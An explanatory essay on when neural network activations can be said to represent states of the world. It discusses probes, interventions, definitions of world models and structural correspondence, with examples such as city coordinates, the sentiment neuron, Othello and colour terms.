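# When Neural Activations Can Be Said to Represent States of the World

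## What it means to say that activations represent the world

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The intermediate numbers it computes carry no labels, yet researchers often describe them as representing something outside the network. They say that a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello represents the board, or that a language model represents where cities are and whether a sentence is true. Such claims are hard to assess, partly because machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy use the word "represent" differently. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare the three fields and doubt that even they would all be satisfied with any single concept of representation.

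### Activations and layers

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list of numbers. These new numbers are the layer's activations for a given input. A layer with two units produces two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. A layer with d units produces a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. In Meta's Llama-2 language models, released in 2023, d ranges from 4,096 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. The model computes one such point at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

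Most language models are transformers, whose layers work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activations h at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) term transforms the information at each position separately. The activations at any layer are the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers so far have added. A quantity may be easy to recover at one layer and hard at another, so anyone claiming that activations represent it has to specify the layer.

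### Probes

To find out what a set of activations has to do with the world, researchers usually fit a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between activations and some target features, within limits on the form of the mapping. "Supervised" means that the researcher supplies the right answers for a set of examples. The features must have a definition that does not depend on the network. The most common probe is linear:

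ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the probe's estimate of the target variable, the quantity that the activations supposedly represent. The researcher fits the probe by choosing the weights that bring ŷ as close as possible to the known values on one set of inputs, then tests it on inputs not used for fitting. If the probe's estimates on these new inputs are good, the target variable is decodable from the activations.

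In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) decoded geographic location from the activations of the Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the linear probe explained about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used in the fitting. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 93%, so they call the representation linear. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

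An accurate probe can still mislead researchers about what activations represent. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and everyday-language instructions into robot movements, gives the example of a probe fitted to the height of the object a robot has been told to pick up. If that object is a red mug in every training example, the probe could do well by tracking the mug's height regardless of the instruction. The study therefore distinguishes weak decodability, which holds on inputs like those used for fitting, from strong decodability, which also holds when the researcher alters the factors that determine the target variable. Even strong decodability doesn't show that the network uses the information. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

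### Directions and interventions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation vector along that direction raises the probe's estimate, and moving it at right angles to that direction leaves the estimate unchanged. Researchers can also find a direction without a probe. For example, they can take a chatbot's average activations on requests it refuses and subtract its average activations on requests it grants, which gives a direction associated with refusal.

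To learn whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activations during a run and watch the output. They may add a multiple of the direction to the activations, or remove their component along it. In an interchange intervention, they give part of the activations the value it takes on a different input. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened more simply, on a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activation went up and down with the release dates of artworks. They held the unit at a series of chosen values while the model completed a sentence dating a famous song, film or book to "19…". Changing this one unit could change the predicted decade for all three works.

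Intervening on activations gives better evidence than any probe can that a network uses the information they carry. But changing activations along one direction may affect several things at once. And if a researcher removes some information and the output stays the same, the network may have had a second copy elsewhere.

### The three parts of a claim

A claim that activations represent the world has three parts: the activations, a description of the world, and a map that assigns each activation pattern a value in that description. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates these with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. The description is a floor plan marked with the robot's position, which leaves out nearly everything in the room. The map goes from the activations of the robot's control network to the floor plan, not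 to the room itself.

Researchers fit a probe to a simplified description of the world that someone has chosen. In the table of cities behind *More than Correlation* (2023), another study of location in language models, Shanghai, a municipality of more than twenty million people, is a single point at 31.1667, 121.4667. Gurnee and Tegmark took their coordinates from a database built from Wikipedia and dropped places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They note that using English Wikipedia skews the data towards the English-speaking world. "The world" in their result is therefore a list of coordinates for places that readers of English look up.

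Other target variables involve more judgement than a coordinate does. Li and colleagues discuss a network, built in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was favourable. They take the unit to represent the writer's sentiment, but the researchers could compare it only with labels that human readers had given to the text.

The Othello network shows how much the choice of labels matters. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained on the same network and game to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature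 and the dataset, and whether it concerns what is decodable or what the network uses.

A researcher also chooses a map class, such as all linear functions, and then uses the data to select one map from it.

### An invented example with three cities

A small example with invented cities and numbers shows how open the question can remain despite a good fit. A network has a layer with two units, whose activations are a₁ and a₂. The names of three cities produce the following values.

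| City | Activations (a₁, a₂) | 10a₁ − 5a₂: longitude in degrees east | a₁ + a₂: newspaper mentions in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | 15 | 3 |
| C | (3, 1) | 25 | 4 |

One linear map predicts a city's longitude perfectly from the layer's activations, and another predicts how often the press mentions the city perfectly from the same activations. A researcher with data on longitude would report that the layer represents longitude, while a colleague with data on press mentions would report that it represents how often the press mentions a city. Neither has made an error, and the quality of fit can't determine which of them is right about the network.

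With only three cities, if the map can also add a constant, as most probes do, some linear map will fit any three values, including the cities' telephone codes. More cities would rule out the telephone codes but might not settle the dispute. A fourth city with activations (4, 2) should lie at 30 degrees east and have 6,000 mentions, and both may well be true.

An intervention could help show which quantity the network uses. Adding (1, 2) to the activations of city A gives (2, 2). The longitude map still returns 10, while the mentions map goes from 1 to 4. If the network now treats the city as better known but gives the same answer about its local time, it is using the combination that tracks mentions. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the longitude by 15 and leaves the mentions unchanged. The network might respond appropriately to both changes, in which case there would be no single quantity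 that it *really* represents.

Real cities raise the same difficulty. *More than Correlation* notes that a city's name may carry information about demographics and economic growth as well as location, and tries to isolate the location by prompting the model with "The latitude and longitude of". This may not help much, because Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the location outright made little or no difference to how well their probes performed.

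Gurnee and Tegmark also consider that the model might store only which country a place is in, while the probe gives each country the coordinates of its centre. In that case the geography would be in the probe rather than the model. To check, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. The probes then placed the missing country's cities less accurately than before, though clearly better than chance. The probes tended to get the country's position relative to other countries right and its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe converts into human ones. They grant that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, following boundaries other than national ones, could still explain the result.

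### Two senses of "representation"

Engineers often use the word "representation" loosely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that in machine learning the word covers any form in which a model holds data internally so that it can compute with them. In the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues describe, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents that thing, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This usage lets researchers compare layers and networks without first settling a philosophical dispute, but it also allows both readings of the three invented cities at once, along with many others.

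In the stronger sense, common in philosophy and cognitive science, a state represents something only if it is about that thing and can therefore be wrong about it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state itself, from its content, which is what the state is about. The vehicle for city B is the point (2, 1). Its content might be "15 degrees east" or "3,000 mentions", and in this sense of "represents", some fact should determine which it is.

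The difference between the two uses is clearest in cases of error. People often see a face in an electric socket. Suppose that one brain area responds in the same way to faces and to such sockets. In the loose sense, the area carries information about "a face or a face-like socket", so its response to a socket is not a mistake. The response counts as a mistake only if the area's state is about faces, and a correlation is not enough to make it about faces.

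The same goes for a probe. Suppose city B lies at 18 degrees east and the longitude map returns 15. In the loose sense, the three-degree gap is just ordinary scatter around a fitted line. In the stronger sense, we can also ask whether the network encodes the wrong longitude or the probe decodes it incorrectly. Williams and colleagues suspect that people in machine learning chose the word "representation" because they assume that activations play the stronger role. If so, they can easily treat evidence for the loose claim as evidence for the stronger one.

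### Four views and three questions

There are four main views of when it is correct to say that activations represent something. According to Li and colleagues, activations contain a model of some part of the world if a simple function, from a class stated in advance, maps them to a simplified description of that part. Theories of structural correspondence hold that activations represent a domain when the relations among the activations match the relations among the things in the domain. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that activations carry information about something, that the network use this information for its task, and that the activations be capable of misrepresenting that thing. On the view associated with causal abstraction, the right map is the one that lets a simple causal model predict the effects of interventions on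 the network.

These views differ on three questions. Can a researcher choose the map so freely that the claim becomes empty? Which of the many possible descriptions of the world do the activations match? And how should the researcher fit and test the map?

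## The view that a simple, stated map is enough

Under the least demanding of the four views, anyone can check whether activations represent a state of the world by using a dataset and a few functions. Li and colleagues proposed this view after hearing heated arguments about whether neural networks have "world models", where it was unclear what people disagreed about. Their definition covers only the state of the world at a given moment, such as a robot's position. They leave for later work the separate question of whether a network can also work out what would happen if the robot turned left.

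People can use such a definition without first agreeing on anything deeper, which is its main advantage. Two researchers who disagree about whether a network understands a room can still agree on whether a linear function takes its activations to the robot's position on a floor plan. If they name the kind of function beforehand, the claim can also turn out to be false. The same test works for animals. Neuroscientists who speak of a map in a rat's brain have found a function from the firing of certain cells to the rat's location. The definition also concerns how a system works, which its performance alone can't reveal. A programmer could write a flawless tic-tac-toe predictor as one long table of move sequences and the resulting boards, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

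### The diagram, one arrow at a time

The scheme starts with the world, W. For a network that reads handwritten digits, W is the people who wrote the digits, with their pens, paper and intentions. Nobody could write W down as a mathematical object, but the scheme only requires knowing something about it, for example that each person was trying to write one of the ten digits.

The observation function α turns a state of the world into an input in X. For the digits, α covers the pen, the camera and the software, and X is the set of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that each input is a list of 784 numbers. The network turns the input into an output in Y, here ten numbers that give its confidence in each digit. Researchers then cut this computation in two at the layer they want to study. The part before the cut, f₁, takes the input to the activations Z, and the part after it, f₂, takes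 the activations to the output:

W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

In a transformer, Z has to include the activations at every position in the text, because later layers can draw on all of them.

Two more functions connect this chain to a simplified world, M, which in this case contains only the ten digits. The modelling function φ₁ goes from W to M, and takes a person writing a seven to "7". The map g goes from Z to M, and a probe is an attempt to find it. There are now two routes from the world to its simplified description, a direct one through φ₁ and a longer one through the camera, the first part of the network and g. The activations contain a model of the world if both routes lead to the same place:

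φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

In the invented example of the three cities, α takes city B to its name, f₁ takes the name to the activations (2, 1), and g computes 10a₁ − 5a₂ and returns 15. An atlas, which serves as φ₁, also gives 15 degrees east. But the two routes agree just as well when M is the number of newspaper mentions. The definition allows a layer to contain more than one model, so this layer contains a model of longitude and a model of newspaper mentions.

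### Why both functions have to be simple

Without further limits, any network would contain a world model. A researcher could pick any g and define φ₁ as whatever comes out of the longer route, so the routes would agree by construction. Suppose g returns the activation of unit 17. This g is as simple as a map can be, but φ₁ then takes a real-world scene to whatever number unit 17 produces, and there may be no other way to describe that number. Requiring φ₁ to be simple excludes such cases.

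We limit g for a different reason. If f₁ passed the image on unchanged and g were a complete digit-recognition network, the two routes would agree, but g would do all the recognising. We would learn that the image contains enough information to identify the digit and that f₁ has not destroyed it, which is mostly a fact about images. In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) gives this reason for using a single matrix as the probe in experiments that decode the situation a text describes. If the probe had been a deep network, its success might have shown only that the probe itself had learned to interpret the text.

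Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions, F_W and F_Z, which the researcher specifies in advance, because a researcher who could widen the class after every failure would eventually find something that fits. g is usually a linear function, but it can also be a function that picks out a single unit or a two-layer network with a limited number of units. For φ₁, they suggest functions that a person can understand, because most worlds of interest have no mathematical form.

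Choosing linear maps has some theoretical support. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a method of training networks on unlabelled data, following the same chain from hidden variables through observations to the network's representation. Under its assumptions, the representation has to be a linear function of the hidden variables, however complicated the observations are. For networks trained in other ways, the preference for linear maps is more of a convention.

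### When the input already contains the model

Even simple functions can give a trivial result. Suppose the camera set the brightness of one corner pixel in proportion to the digit in each image. A linear map could then recover the digit from the input or from any layer that kept the pixel. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no function k in F_X, the comparable class of functions on inputs, gives the same output as the network and the map together, k(x) = g(f₁(x)). They add two warnings about how much an ordinary-looking input can contain.

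Co-occurrence statistics are counts of how often words appear near one another in text. Towns in the same country tend to be mentioned near the same currency, language and politicians, so their counts are similar. A researcher can use standard linear algebra to compress the counts into a few hundred numbers per word, and these numbers already contain a rough linear model of geography and of many social relations. Li and colleagues point out that vectors made this way are very close to those of GloVe, a well-known method of representing words as lists of numbers. The compression matters because raw counts have so many dimensions that some linear map will take them to almost anything.

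Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well such word associations predict where places are and when historical figures died, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Barenholtz used static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. These vectors give each word one fixed list of 300 numbers whatever the context, and Barenholtz averaged them over the words in each name. Linear probes on these averages explained 50–59% of the variation in the coordinates of new places and 42–57% of the variation in years of death. Some of the associations behind these results are easy to recognise. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

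Probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B did considerably better, at about 87% for coordinates and 78% for years of death. But an averaged name vector can't distinguish two towns called Springfield. When Barenholtz instead used static vectors for specific Wikipedia articles, they explained 79% of the variation in coordinates and 80% in years of death, compared with 89–90% and 82% for Llama-2-7B on the same items. Llama-2-7B's median error for places was still much smaller, at 758 kilometres compared with 2,448. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because someone has already worked out which town each name refers to. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding isn't enough to distinguish a model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model.

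It is less clear what these numbers mean for the "learned" condition, because that condition concerns the input to a single run, while co-occurrence statistics describe the whole training text. A language model receives a town's name as a few token numbers, which contain little geography beyond hints in the spelling. Barenholtz also probed the vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to these tokens before any layer has processed them. Averaged over the name, these vectors explained only 53% of the variation in latitude and 60% in longitude. If they count as the input, the map at the later layer clearly meets the condition. The network would then have learned something, but whether it learned more than a refined set of word associations remains open. Li and colleagues don't separate these two questions, though they say more work is needed to show that the place and time results reveal a learned model.

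Their other warning comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. If a system's state consists of n numbers and changes by a fixed smooth rule, and we can observe only one number at each step, a single observation loses most of the state. But according to a theorem Floris Takens published in 1980, 2n + 1 successive observations are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct the whole state. Reconstruction fails if two different states produce the same observations. Intuitively, a pair of states has 2n numbers that can vary, and each observation on which the two must agree removes one degree of freedom, so normally no two different states agree on all 2n + 1 observations.

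The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next angle from the previous five, and a probe can read the speed from its activations even though the network was never given the speed. The five angles already determine the full state. By the definition, the network has not learned a model of the speed, because the speed is roughly the difference between the last two angles divided by the time between them, which is a linear function of the input.

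The pendulum's energy, by contrast, depends on the squares of the speed and (for small swings) the angle, so no linear function of the window gives it. If a linear probe could recover the energy from the activations, the model would count as learned, even though the window already determined the energy. Takens's theorem guarantees only that the input contains a possibly distorted copy of the state. Whether undoing the distortion counts as learning depends on the class of functions the researcher has chosen.

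A linear function of 8,192 activations has far more adjustable weights than one of 784 pixels, so a probe may succeed on the activations simply because it has more weights to adjust. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the network with a random function from inputs to activations, an idea they take from work on control tasks.

They also say that if the input already contains a model, we learn nothing about f₁ by finding one in the activations. This seems too strong, because networks often discard information. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, generated images from four slowly changing quantities and added a conspicuous distraction. A linear map from the images explained about 85% of the variation in the quantities. The network's internal state explained only 10% after training with a single number as the prediction target, and 76.5% after training with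 a target that covered all four quantities. So finding that a layer has kept something plain in the input can still be evidence about the training, even if nothing was "learned" in the sense of the definition.

### Outputs, causes and contexts

A similar problem can arise at the output end of the network. If someone trains a network to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, its later layers have to contain that distinction. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives M. They are not using the word in its other common machine learning sense, which describes abilities that appear suddenly during training.

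A learned and emergent model might still have nothing to do with what the network does. Suppose that a layer has two halves and that everything after it reads only the second. The first half could contain a perfect floor plan without affecting a single movement of the robot. Li and colleagues call a model *causally complete* if its value determines the output, so that some function φ₂ from M to Y satisfies

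f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for all activations z

Two activation patterns with the same value in M must then produce the same output, however else they differ. The hypothetical robot vacuum would satisfy this condition if its motors depended only on its position on the floor plan. They think that small networks trained on clock arithmetic could satisfy it, but that anything like ChatGPT probably would not.

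For most purposes they settle for less. The researcher picks one aspect of the output, A, along with a function h that reads this aspect from the output, and requires only that the model determine A:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect also has to vary. If A were the language of the text and the network only ever wrote English, any model would pass. On ordinary inputs, a unit that only correlates with the real cause would satisfy the equation, so Li and colleagues suggest testing it on activations that no input produces, which requires an intervention. In a transformer, an edit at one position in one layer may have a weak effect because the other positions still carry the old information. Researchers got better results editing the Othello network's board when they changed several layers.

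A *local* world model meets these conditions only for some states of the world, W′. An example is the world model in a language model tuned on descriptions of a small, closed setting. In one of the experiments that Andreas describes, the text described beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour and mix them, and the probe was used to identify what each beaker contained afterwards. Nobody showed that the same world model played any part when the network processed text about something else. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

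### The sentiment neuron

Their main worked example is a network from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford and colleagues trained the network, which had 4,096 units, for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted linear classifiers of sentiment to the units, with a penalty that discouraged using many units at once, and noticed that one unit stood out. A simple threshold on this unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

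| Part of the scheme | The sentiment neuron |
|---|---|
| World W | The writers of the reviews, their emotions and their surroundings |
| Observation function α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input X | The text of a review |
| First part of the network, f₁ | The computation up to the values of the units |
| Activations Z | The values of the 4,096 units |
| Second part of the network, f₂ | The remaining computation |
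| Output Y | A prediction of the next character |
| Simplified world M | The writer's sentiment |
| Modelling function φ₁ | A human labeller's judgement, from the class of functions a labeller can compute quickly |
| Map g | The value of the sentiment neuron, from the class of functions that pick out one unit |
| Aspect of the output, A | The sentiment of the text that the network writes |
| Function h from Y to A | A human judgement of that text |
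| Function φ₂ from M to A | Positive goes to positive, negative to negative |

The last three rows describe an intervention. Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1 for every character. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about blank packages and broken products. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, and one opened with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The model is causal with respect to sentiment but far from complete, since knowing that a writer is annoyed isn't enough to predict the next letter. The scheme also isn't quite an exact fit here, because Y is a single character and a judge needs a whole passage to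 assess sentiment.

Whether the model counts as learned depends on how the researcher describes the input X. The map g picks out one unit, so the comparable function on the input would pick out one character of the review, and no single character reveals the writer's mood. But Radford and colleagues also list a linear classifier that works on runs of up to three words, and it reached 91.87% on the same film reviews. If we describe the input by its short phrases instead of its characters, a linear function of the input comes within half a percentage point of the neuron.

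Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the sentiment neuron is. They removed it and found that a classifier using the remaining units did about as well as before. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment neuron. These results make it hard to believe Radford and colleagues' suggestion that a single unit contains nearly all the network's information about sentiment. They don't contradict the definition, which requires only that some simple map exist and allows there to be many. They also don't affect the intervention result, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't determine what the network writes. In more recent language models, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found sentiment mostly along one direction in activation space and confirmed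 by intervention that the direction affects the output. The right class for g in those models is the linear functions, and a researcher who had committed to single units might well have missed the direction.

### Labels, simplicity and approximate agreement

The table also shows a weakness in the modelling function. The labeller sees only the text, so the "direct" route from W to M passes through the input. If a disappointed customer writes a sarcastic rave and the labeller marks it as positive, a network that makes the same mistake is counted as correct. The coordinates of cities don't have this problem, because surveyors measured them without consulting the text that the network reads.

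Another difficulty is that nobody has a general measure of simplicity for functions on the world. Li and colleagues admit that "human-interpretable" is vague and that terms such as "is grammatical" or "is socially toxic" are hard to formalise. Precise measures exist for artificial worlds. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers on-or-off hidden variables and measures a function's complexity by its degree, roughly the largest number of variables it has to combine at once. The paper proves that networks biased towards low-degree functions recover the hidden variables under mild assumptions, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture. To use degree for Amazon reviews, someone would first have to list the on-or-off variables that make up a customer's life, and a different list would make different functions simple.

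In *Beyond World Models*, which discusses world models in general, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) criticize the choice of what goes into M. They note that researchers probe for states that seem meaningful to people, such as the squares of a board. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter in which a network of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks whether each domino is standing could predict this, but the explanation is that 641 is prime. We could add "641 is prime" to the list of states, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that a framework that admits such abstract states explains less and becomes harder to refute. Their objection is stronger against the bare statement that a network "has a world model" than against a claim in Li and colleagues' form, because a researcher who puts primality into M still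 has to produce a simple g that reads it from the activations, and may fail.

Real networks never satisfy the equations exactly, so Li and colleagues allow approximate agreement, and how close it must be depends on the context. Andreas reports that the probe described about 75% of the beakers correctly, while assuming that no beaker ever changed would have been right 63% of the time. If the probe got all the unchanged beakers right, it got only about a third of the changed ones. Andreas also thinks that, for the most part, the network probably stores with each object what the text has recently said about it and what follows from that. Li and colleagues accept scores of this kind as reasonable evidence that a network has done more than memorise surface statistics, but they grant that it may combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. We can't tell from an average score whether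 a network has a slightly inaccurate model of everything or an exact model of some cases and a rule of thumb for the rest.

### A good map and bad routes

The definition has not become standard. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that there is still no universally accepted definition of a world model and that people apply the term to both video generators and planning systems. Some researchers have adopted the distinction between containing a model and using it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) credit Li and colleagues with formalising this distinction, and their own results show what it leaves out.

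Beckmann and colleagues studied a transformer that earlier researchers had trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. It predicted legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map those researchers reconstructed from its outputs was a tangle, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann and colleagues looked at the activations instead. From one layer, they could detect the taxi's presence with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination, which it never did without the edit. By the standard of a simple map with a causal effect on the output, this network has a good model of Manhattan.

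On long trips unlike those in its training, the network still made at least one illegal move in 8.5% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the errors to crowding. The activation directions that represent 4,516 intersections share a small part of the activation space, and when the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct position during the ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network also relies on a separate "compass", a set of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still makes legal turns but seldom reaches distant destinations.

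Beckmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should study a network's "world modeling" instead of asking whether it *has* a world model. By this they mean the several abilities by which a network represents its surroundings, keeps track of its place in them and acts on both. Li and colleagues could accept all these findings, since they deliberately set behaviour aside and expect most models to explain only part of it. But a test for the presence of a map is a poor guide to how well a network will navigate. The taxi's position was just as easy to decode from a smaller network trained on the same kind of rides, yet 96.7% of the smaller network's long trips were free of illegal moves, compared with 91.5% of the larger network's.

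## The view that matching structure makes a representation

The map in Li and colleagues' definition assigns a value to each activation pattern separately. On structural accounts, by contrast, internal states represent a domain at least partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things in the domain. For example, a dot on a railway map has little in common with a station, but the dots are in the same order along the line as the stations.

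Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. In the simplest case there is a set of internal states with a relation R, a set of outside things with a relation S, and a function m that assigns a thing to each state, so that

v₁ R v₂ exactly when m(v₁) S m(v₂)

R and S can be quite different relations, because only their patterns have to match. As Williams explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), perhaps the most famous example is the place cells in the mammalian hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the animal is in a particular familiar place. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections and tend to be active together, so the connections among the cells mirror the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, a rat can run this network "offline" to find the shortest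 way to a goal. If a strong connection joined the cells for two places with a wall between them, the rat would plan a route it couldn't walk. The account therefore allows a representation to be wrong.

The three invented cities show that what a layer corresponds to depends on the relation chosen. In activation space, B and C are 1 apart, A and B about 1.4, and A and C about 2.2. The gaps in newspaper mentions come in the same order, at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The gaps in longitude don't, because B and C are 10 degrees apart and A and B only 5. If R is plain distance between activations, the layer corresponds to mentions better than to longitude. If R is the difference in 10a₁ − 5a₂, it corresponds to longitude perfectly. A structural account needs some reason to prefer one relation to the other.

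### The octopus

Structural accounts matter for language models because of a well-known argument that a system trained only on text can represent only text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and gradually learns which signals occur in similar contexts. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with messages much like those the other would have sent. When the islander writes about coconuts, the octopus replies sensibly. But it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal to one, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the messages mean, and they think the same is true of language models.

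They asked whether such a system understands language, but Williams points out that the same worry arises for its internal states. The worry is most serious for anyone who thinks that a state can be about coconuts only if coconuts cause it or correlate with it. A defender of the octopus could reply that its states correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts, but the second correlation is poor because people constantly talk about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary.

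Søgaard (2023), in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus*, appeals to structural correspondence. Text can carry the pattern of relations among objects, even to a system that has never encountered the objects. If people write about neighbouring towns in similar ways, a system trained only on that text could arrange its internal states for the towns roughly as the towns lie on a map. Whether real models do this is an empirical question.

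### Colours, places and dates

Colour is a good test because psychologists have already measured its structure. In the CIELAB colour space, each colour is a point with coordinates for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, and the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the activations of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, none of which had seen an image. They took the 18 English colour terms used most often in a study where 51 speakers named 330 colour samples. They put each term into hundreds of simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations for that term.

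Abdou and colleagues then made two tables, one showing how similar the activations were for each pair of colour terms and the other showing how similar the colours themselves were. They used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, to measure how closely the order of the pairs matched between the tables. At the best layer, τ was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. A τ of 0.24 means that the tables rank two pairs of colours in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match is weak but not an accident, since it disappeared when they shuffled the colours. It also depended on context. When the models received a colour word without a surrounding sentence, BERT's average τ across layers fell to 0.01.

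Their other method, a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates, gave results that look much better but are hard to interpret. The map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation for BERT, and 78 for ELECTRA, than it did when the coordinates were randomly reassigned to the samples. But the activation vector for each colour sample was an average of the vectors for the terms speakers had used to name it, weighted by how many speakers used each term (for example, 40 for green and 11 for turquoise). A linear map can recover these proportions from almost any 18 distinct vectors in a space with enough dimensions, and the proportions alone predict much of a sample's colour, whatever the language model has learned. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't control for this, because it also breaks the link between names and colours. The comparison of tables avoids the problem and is the better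 evidence of matching structure.

Gurnee and Tegmark used six datasets of places and dates, one of which was the world map. For the largest Llama-2 model, the table shows the share of variation that a linear probe explained on new items.

| Dataset | Target variable | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Latitude and longitude | 91% |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 86% |
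| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 36% |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 84% |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 89% |
| New York Times headlines | Publication date | 75% |

Several of their checks bear on structure rather than raw accuracy. When they compressed the activations to a few dozen numbers before fitting the probe, it put places and events in roughly the right order, but it needed many more numbers to get the actual coordinates and dates right. The probes lost some accuracy in the test with left-out countries, described earlier. For a place in a country used to fit the probe, about 7% of the other places had predicted positions closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For a place in a left-out country, the figure was 16%, where chance would give 50%. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5%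 to 11.9%. Most of the probes also carried over from one kind of thing to another, for example from cities to natural landmarks. These results are about what we should expect if the activations preserve relations between places rather than coordinates in degrees.

### Why a match is not enough

Williams argues that none of this shows that the models represent colours or places, because structural correspondences are too easy to find. With enough freedom to choose states, relations and a pairing, one can find a correspondence between almost any two structures. This objection goes back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. The distances between points in the activation space of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids.

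Most philosophers who favour structural accounts therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, so that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at a task. The rat gets to the food because its network of cells resembles the maze, and it would get there less often if the resemblance were poorer. Williams, who draws heavily on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides this requirement into two tests.

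**Causal sensitivity** means that processes inside the system respond to the structure that matches the world. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their colours happen to mirror some pattern in the person's surroundings. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, make a similar point about probes. If we throw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond can read.

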